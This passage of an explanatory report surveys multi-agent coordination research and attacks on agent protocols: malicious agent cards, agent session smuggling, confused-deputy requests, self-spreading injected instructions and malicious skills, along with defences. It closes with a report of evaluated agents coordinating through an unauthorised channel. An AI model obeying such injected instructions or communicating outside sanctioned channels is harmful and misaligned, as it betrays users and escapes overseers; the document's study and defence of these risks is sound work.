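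Agents built on different models sometimes coordinated better than copies of the same model. In the games with the most conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini earned 79.8% of the highest joint score together, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each played with a copy of itself. This is encouraging for agents from different organisations, although the advantage of mixed pairs shrank when their goals were more compatible.

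### Mistakes that nobody corrects

An early misunderstanding does little harm if someone corrects it in time. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 debates in which groups of agents discussed a question over several rounds and reached the wrong answer. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. Language models labelled the errors, and people checked a sample of the labels.

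The most common label, in 94.9% of these debates, was a failure to recover from or correct an error. That figure is not very informative on its own, because any debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct itself. A comparison with 500 successful debates, which a model labelled without being given their outcomes, is more useful.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
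|---|---|---|
| Mistake in reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong view of the question that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups made reasoning mistakes as often as failed ones, so the main difference was what happened after the mistakes. Many failures began in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. Agents that started in the minority with the right answer changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates and failed to do so in 13.5%. These groups often agreed too soon, whereas the groups discussed earlier, which had to settle on a common number, mostly ran out of time without agreeing. A protocol that pushes agents towards quick agreement could therefore worsen results on some tasks.

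Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but giving agents access to relevant documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required several pieces of evidence. These results come from debates between open-weight models, some small, and may not apply to stronger models or to teams that divide up a project.

Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced a broader taxonomy, MAST, in 2025. According to Pitre and colleagues, it attributes failures to system design, misalignment between agents and weak verification. The three causes in CooperBench mostly concern misalignment, but better verification could have caught several of them. For example, the missing check at lines 100 to 104 did damage only because nothing compared the agent's report with its code.

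### Recording commitments and checking the work

The Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol (*AECP*; Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison automatically. Agents must fill in structured records instead of sending each other free-form messages. The *harness*, the software that runs the agents and carries out their actions, acts on these records.

A leader agent first divides a programming project into modules and assigns them to workers. If one worker's module depends on another's, the two coordinate through a *contract*:

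1. The first worker records what its module will provide, including the names of its functions, how to call them and what they return.
2. The harness creates placeholders for these functions, so the second worker can start writing code that uses them. The second worker registers which ones it relies on.
3. When the first worker submits its module, the harness compares the code with the contract. If they don't match, it rejects the submission, and the worker must correct the code or revise the contract.
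4. If the worker revises the contract, the harness notifies everyone who relies on the changed part. They can't finish their own work until they have read the new version.

The workers can also record useful discoveries, such as that a function returns nothing when a user doesn't exist. The harness shows the record to other workers when they open the relevant code, so they don't have to remember an earlier message.

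Under this protocol, the hotel agent booking the traveller's trip would register that its booking depends on the date of the train. If the train agent changed the date to the 15th, the harness would stop the hotel agent from finishing until it had read the change. The hotel agent could still book the 14th after reading it, because the protocol leaves each agent to adapt its own work. Preventing that mistake would take another rule to compare the two dates.

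Xue and colleagues tested the protocol on 172 projects that agents had to build from a written description. They compared it with a single agent, a *free-form team* whose workers sent ordinary messages, and an *integrator team* whose workers built their modules separately before a manager combined them. All the teams had three workers and used the same plan, tools and models. The table shows the average share of hidden tests that the finished code passed on Doc2Repo, one of the three benchmarks, for four of the five models.

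| Model | Single agent | Free-form team | Integrator team | AECP team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Sonnet 5 in June, so these results are much more current than those from CooperBench. The coordination gap persists for Opus 4.8, where a free-form team passed a share of the tests 0.19 lower than one agent working alone. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the single agent's score rose by 0.12 and the free-form team's by only 0.01. But Sonnet 5 did about as well in a free-form team as alone, and GLM-5.2 did slightly better in a team. Scores varied by 0.01 to 0.05 between runs, so the smallest differences mean little.

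Across all five models and three benchmarks, AECP scored 28.2% higher than the free-form teams, 8.5% higher than the integrator teams and 10.6% higher than the single agents. It took 16.5% less time than the free-form teams and 24.9% less than the integrator teams. With Opus 4.8 on Doc2Repo, it mainly removed the losses that teamwork had caused, bringing the team back only to the level of a single agent.

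AECP improved on a single agent but used 46% more tokens on average. On easy tasks, however, one agent working alone got the best score in the least time and with the fewest tokens, in a single run with Opus 4.6. When Xue and colleagues let the leader choose the team size, it gave 39 of 104 projects to a single worker. The average time fell by 18.6%, and the average score stayed the same.

The free-form team is a good control for the protocol as a whole, since everything else was equal. But the comparison can't show which part of the protocol helped, because AECP removes messages, delivers discoveries and checks contracts all at once. Xue and colleagues also added the parts one at a time with Opus 4.6, starting from the integrator team. Letting workers share a workspace and their discoveries reduced token use by 25.5%, and adding contracts reduced it by another 13.2%. This test measured only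 token use, so it doesn't show how much the contracts improved the code. The harness found a contract violation in 54% of projects, so the contracts were at least in active use.

The harness checks the form of the code without running it. It can detect a missing function or the wrong number of inputs, but a function with the right name and inputs can still return the wrong answer. In the CooperBench example, a program could have checked the default setting if the contract had listed it, but this would not have helped if both agents had written down the wrong setting.

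AECP also depends on a leader that sees the whole project, workers that use one workspace, and a harness that everyone trusts. These conditions don't hold between the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent. Before using AECP, the two organisations would have to agree on who runs the harness and what it may inspect, much as they would have to agree on a platform to hold a deposit.

### Better protocols or better-trained models

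Xue and colleagues want to move some responsibility for coordination from the agents to the software around them. AECP is good evidence for this view because the same models produced better code under different rules. Yadav and colleagues doubled GPT-5-mini's output with three sentences of instructions. A protocol can also help now, with existing models.

Khatua and colleagues also recommend commitments that agents can check, but they consider the models' lack of social intelligence the deeper problem and propose training that rewards coordination. They had repeatedly revised the agents' instructions, with only marginal improvements. Yao and colleagues' finding that agents broke agreements under full information supports this view, as does the performance of o3, which remained below a third of the optimum even with explicit instructions to share.

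*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether advice from research on human teamwork could make up for this. Some agents received only a basic role description, while others were also told to maintain a shared understanding and keep track of their teammates. In a trading game, each agent could make one shape cheaply but needed other shapes to complete its orders. With the extra instructions, Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents accepted 66.7% of trade offers instead of 36.8%, and their average earnings rose from 285 to 305. The share of agents that completed all their orders stayed at 33%. GPT-5.5 agents accepted slightly more offers and earned exactly as much as before. The instructions seem to have made the agents more agreeable but not much more effective, though the completion rates appear to rest on very few agents.

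None of these experiments trained a model to coordinate and then measured the result. They show that advice and information are often insufficient, which is a reason to try training but doesn't establish that it would work. The strongest evidence that training matters comes from the free-sharing game, where Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the optimum and o3 reached 17% with the same instructions and incentives. The difference must come from how developers built these models. The scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 suggest that general improvements to a model don't automatically make it a better teammate, so developers may have to train for coordination specifically.

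Protocols are useful between agents that don't know each other because one side can insist on a check without having any influence over how the other side's model was trained. A traveller's agent, for example, can refuse to proceed until it and the hotel agent have recorded the same date. A program can compare the dates every time, but it can't anticipate everything the agents should tell each other. If the traveller's train is changed to one that arrives after midnight, the hotel agent needs to ask whether reception will still be open, and comparing dates won't prompt it to ask.

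## Attacks from inside an authenticated exchange

Suppose the hotel's agent confirms the room at $185 and adds that the traveller's agent must cancel her other reservations to complete the booking. The message carries the hotel's valid signature and arrives over an encrypted connection. The signature shows only that the holder of the hotel's key wrote the message, not whether the traveller's agent should follow the instruction.

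An ordinary booking program would be in no danger, because it has no field for such a demand. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the traveller's request and the hotel's message as one sequence of tokens. The developer can put markers around the hotel's message and tell the model to treat everything inside them as data. But the markers and the rule are also text, and the model may follow the hotel's demand anyway. Security researchers call it *prompt injection* when a model follows text it received as data. The attacker doesn't have to impersonate anyone or force a downgrade. A dishonest hotel can do it under its own name, and so can an intruder who has taken over an honest hotel's agent.

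### Agent cards written to win the task

An agent card reaches the other agent's model before the two agents exchange any messages. A client that puts the card directly into its model's context relies on the description doing nothing more than informing the model's choice.

In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a security consultant connected a host agent to four dummy agents and asked it to convert pounds into dollars. One was a currency converter. Another had a card that exaggerated its abilities and included an instruction to choose it. The host's model identified the currency converter as the best match for the request but chose the other agent. This single example shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works.

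A card can also influence which agent a model chooses without containing any instructions. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 106 requests for plane tickets and varied the wording of otherwise identical cards. The models chose the agent with the more positive description about 98% of the time. That figure overstates the effect because the other description was deliberately negative, and no airline would describe itself that way. When the two descriptions were closer in tone, the models still chose the more positive one 84% of the time. A card that repeated the same description three times was chosen about 90% of the time.

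*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested more serious deception on a system built from the A2A project's official samples. In one test, a model had to pick the one genuine card out of eleven; the other ten were slightly altered copies. Across several models, the failure rate was about 82%, little better than the 91% expected from random guessing. The models had only the text of the cards, and a good copy may contain no sign that it is a copy. To tell the cards apart, the client needs a signature and a key it already trusts.

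In another test, an agent's card looked harmless, but its server also did things the card didn't mention. The rest of the system never detected this, and in the travel scenario its score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.68. A valid signature would not have helped, since the agent's real owner wrote the card.

Most cards in use today seem harmless. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid A2A cards. Two people judged each card by its text and classified 282 as harmless, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent and included a line that called it the top recommendation for such tools. The researchers did not test whether any agent obeyed that line. The two judges initially disagreed about ten cards, always over whether a card was harmless or suspicious.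 This distinction is hard to make because a boast such as "industry-leading" can be either manipulation or ordinary advertising.

### Instructions slipped into a session

When the responder sets an A2A task to "input required", the initiator's agent tends to treat whatever the responder asks for as relevant to the task.

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how a dishonest responder can exploit this assumption. It called the attack *agent session smuggling*. In both demonstrations, a user asked a financial assistant for market news, and the assistant passed the request to a research agent that the attacker controlled.

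- In one demonstration, the research agent asked a series of harmless-looking questions before it answered. The financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation.
- In the other, the research agent's extra requests led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not ordered.

The user still received the news summary, and a normal chat window would not have shown the exchange in between. Unit 42 gives no success rates and had not seen the attack in use. It says the attack reveals no flaw in A2A itself, because the same attack is possible in any protocol that keeps earlier messages. Unit 42 considers MCP less exposed because MCP servers usually handle each call in isolation. But an MCP server can now ask for more input halfway through a call, so the difference may have narrowed.

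Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025), in *ConVerse*, measured how often attacks in such conversations succeed. An assistant with access to a user's emails, calendar and financial records planned a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with a malicious service agent. The service agent made 611 attempts to extract private details. In another 253, it tried to get the assistant to do things like cancel an appointment, send a damaging email or accept an expensive extra. It gave a plausible, task-related reason for each request. The table shows the results for travel.

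| Model | Attempts that extracted private details | Attempts that led to a harmful action or choice | Share of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 18% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 83% |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The pattern is weaker for harmful actions, because Claude Sonnet 4 completed nearly as much of the plan as GPT-5 but rarely did what the attacker wanted, which shows that an assistant can be useful without obeying an attacker. The leaks vary in seriousness. Some count because the assistant gave more detail than necessary, such as saying that the user's parents visit every month from Vancouver when "needs a guest room" would have been enough.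 Newer models may do better, but the attacks could also improve.

An initiator can also misuse the "input required" state. It can open many tasks and never answer the responder's questions, which leaves the responder with no capacity for other initiators. This attack worked every time in the tests by Li and colleagues.

### Borrowed authority

The hotel's agent can't cancel the traveller's train booking, but her assistant can. If the hotel's agent persuades the assistant to cancel it, the railway receives a validly signed request with a delegation chain that permits cancellation, and assumes the request reflects her wishes. Security researchers call the assistant a *confused deputy*, meaning a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

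*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment in which every language model ran a malicious command when another agent asked it to. The models also answered the legitimate part of the request correctly, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. They seemed to treat requests from agents less strictly than requests from people, which is a risk in an open network, where the other agent may belong to anyone.

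The deputy can also be an agent that merely passes messages on. Li and colleagues tested two versions of this attack, and both succeeded in every trial:

- A user sends the host agent a link to an address inside another organisation's private network. The host forwards it to that organisation's agent, which has access to the address and returns what it finds there.
- A remote agent returns a document with a hidden script, and the host forwards it to the user. The researchers counted this as a success if the document reached the client agent with its test content intact, so the result does not show that a browser would have run the script.

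Qiao and colleagues tried something similar with a small Llama 3 model. A root agent could pass requests to another agent that could read files but was told to leave sensitive ones alone. A plain request for a sensitive file succeeded in two of five attempts, and when the user falsely claimed that the file was harmless, the request succeeded in all five. Five attempts are too few to measure the effect of the lie, but they show that telling an agent to leave a file alone protects the file much less than removing the agent's access to it.

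### Instructions that travel along a chain

Once the hotel's agent has misled the traveller's assistant, the assistant may repeat the harmful instruction to the agent that books her train. The train agent receives it from a trusted partner, with that partner's valid signature. The signature identifies the last sender but not where the instruction originated. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a lasting weakness, because agents further down the chain can't independently check where an analysis came from. The attacker doesn't need access to the channel between the assistant and the train agent, since the assistant forwards the instruction itself.

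*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents. Attacks through messages between the agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks designed to spread from one agent to the rest succeeded 28% of the time. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often when the client used more servers. In its MCP tests with one compromised server, the success rate was 58.4% with two servers and 78.3% with five.

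Some instructions can keep spreading without further work by the attacker. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates one that stays with an infected agent across sessions and spreads to other agents through shared channels. It works because the agent can't tell its owner's instructions from anyone else's in the channel. An instruction can also spread without a message. *When Child Inherits* (2026) points out that a new agent may inherit its creator's memory, including anything harmful in it. A booking agent that runs for only an hour could therefore be compromised from the start.

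### What attackers have used so far

Apart from the cryptocurrency card, these examples come from researchers' own tests. There is better evidence of real attacks involving *agent skills*, packages of instructions and code that users install to give an agent new abilities. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) documents malicious skills in real use, including one that looked like a simple calculator. It reports 632 vulnerabilities and two main kinds of malicious skill, one that steals data and one that uses instructions to take control of the agent.

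Attackers are already hiding instructions for agents in text that looks harmless. But a skill is easier to exploit than an A2A message, because the user installs it and it typically gets all of the user's privileges on the computer. The study doesn't show how often agents attack each other through A2A. Only 310 public cards were found, so there may not yet be many targets.

### Warnings and filters

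The easiest defence is to warn the model. In *Breaking the Protocol*, an instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the attack success rate from 61.3% to 47.2%. The wording can make a large difference. Qiao and colleagues hid a command in a web page and asked an agent to summarise the page. When the agent's instructions listed forbidden actions, the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time. Adding a specific step for how to respond cut this to 4% or less. However, a real attacker would vary the attack to get around the better wording, and the researchers did not test this.

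Li and colleagues placed a commercial-grade filter, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, in front of their A2A system to check messages before they reached the agent. Without the filter, each of these attacks had succeeded every time.

| Attack | Success with the filter |
|---|---|
| Opening tasks and never answering the questions | 85–91% |
| Sending agents round in circles | 66–73% |
| Getting an agent to open a private address | 23–48% |
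| Returning a document with a script | 91–94% |

The filter worked best against private addresses, which follow a recognisable pattern. A message that opens one more task looks normal, so a filter that reads one message at a time can't easily detect a flood. Limiting each client's unfinished tasks would deal with floods directly and needs no language model, but it could also turn away a busy travel agency.

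Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models as filters for agent cards, using the 310 real cards and another 600 they made by adding attacks to harmless cards. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Real suspicious or malicious cards flagged, out of 28 | Real harmless cards flagged, out of 282 | Added attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 91.0% |
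| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 68.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 33.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged every untrustworthy card but would also have excluded nearly half the honest businesses. Even with GPT-5.5, more than a third of the flagged cards were harmless. GPT-5.5 took about 4.4 seconds per card, roughly 70 times as long as the whole A2A handshake in Varshney's test. A client could, however, store the verdict until the card changes. No filter of this kind can verify a plausible claim, because it reads the card without testing the agent.

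The attacks in these tests were also fixed in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the 97% detection rate for agent cards could fall sharply once attackers start testing their cards against the filter.

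### Typed fields and a reader that cannot act

A stronger approach is to assume that some attacks will mislead the model and to limit what can happen as a result. One way is to keep free text from reaching the model. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) notes that the parts of a traditional program communicate through typed interfaces, which carry no instructions about how to behave. Similarly, part of an A2A message can contain structured data instead of text, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The hotel's agent could send the price as a number, the night as a date and the cancellation terms as one of a few codes. A program would reject anything else before the traveller's model reads it, so the date field could not carry an instruction to cancel a train.

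This works only for values a program can check. A remarks field reintroduces free text, and a correctly formatted link can still point to a private address. The hotel can also send a false price in the right format. The main drawback is that any fixed format gives up flexibility.

If the agents do need free text, the developer can separate the model that reads it from the one that acts. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues do this in their card filter, where the reading model has no tools, no memory and no earlier conversation. A malicious card can still trick that model into giving the wrong verdict, but can't make it do anything else.

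Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to whole tasks in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. For the hotel booking, their method would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads only the traveller's request and writes a short program, which asks for a price, compares it with her limit and books the room if it is low enough.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the hotel's message and extracts the price.
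3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and blocks any action that breaks its rules for that value.

If the hotel's message includes an instruction to cancel her train, the program has no step for doing so. At worst, the second model returns the wrong price. In tests on office, banking and travel tasks, this system completed 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. The drop in completed tasks could be larger in a negotiation, because the planner can't always know the next step before the counterpart replies.

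### Permissions tied to the task

Software can also limit an agent's authority to what the current task needs. While the financial assistant waits for market news, it could have permission only to receive news. The software would then block any attempt to buy shares, regardless of the model's output. In tests of a system that isolates MCP servers from each other, *Breaking the Protocol* found that attacks across servers succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 47.2% when the model only had a warning. The researchers designed the system they tested, so an independent test would be more convincing.

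Unit 42 proposes a looser version, in which the agent stores the purpose of the original request and ends the session if the counterpart strays too far from it. This might have caught the share purchase, but Unit 42 did not measure how well it works. It would probably be less effective against the attacks in *ConVerse*, which stay close to the subject, as when a hotel asks about past trips so that it can recommend a better room.

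The same principle applies to data. Gomaa and colleagues report that in the insurance and property tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked details unrelated to the task in 58% to 72% of attempts. Keeping those details from the assistant would have prevented these leaks without making the plan worse. But the assistant also leaked details relevant to the plan in 91% to 94% of attempts. Access limits can't easily prevent those leaks, because the assistant needs the information and has to judge how much to share.

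As with a narrow delegation chain, the drawback is that the agent may have to go back to the traveller when something unexpected happens, such as the hotel being full.

### Confirmation outside the channel

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions, if the request reaches the person through a channel the language model can't influence. An ordinary program could pause the cancellation of the train and send the traveller a notification with the train's date and the refund. The program should take these details from the pending action itself, because if the assistant's model wrote the notification and had been misled, it could describe the cancellation as a routine step in the hotel booking. AP2 applies the same principle to payments by showing its mandates on a trusted surface.

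Confirmation takes the traveller's time, and as with purchases, too many requests defeat its purpose. It also does little to prevent leaks, because an assistant that answers the hotel's questions one at a time may never take an action that seems important enough to need approval.

### Communication outside the protocol

All of these defences apply to messages in channels that the designers know about. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation the month before had coordinated through an unauthorised channel. Agents that are given a protocol can therefore still communicate outside it.
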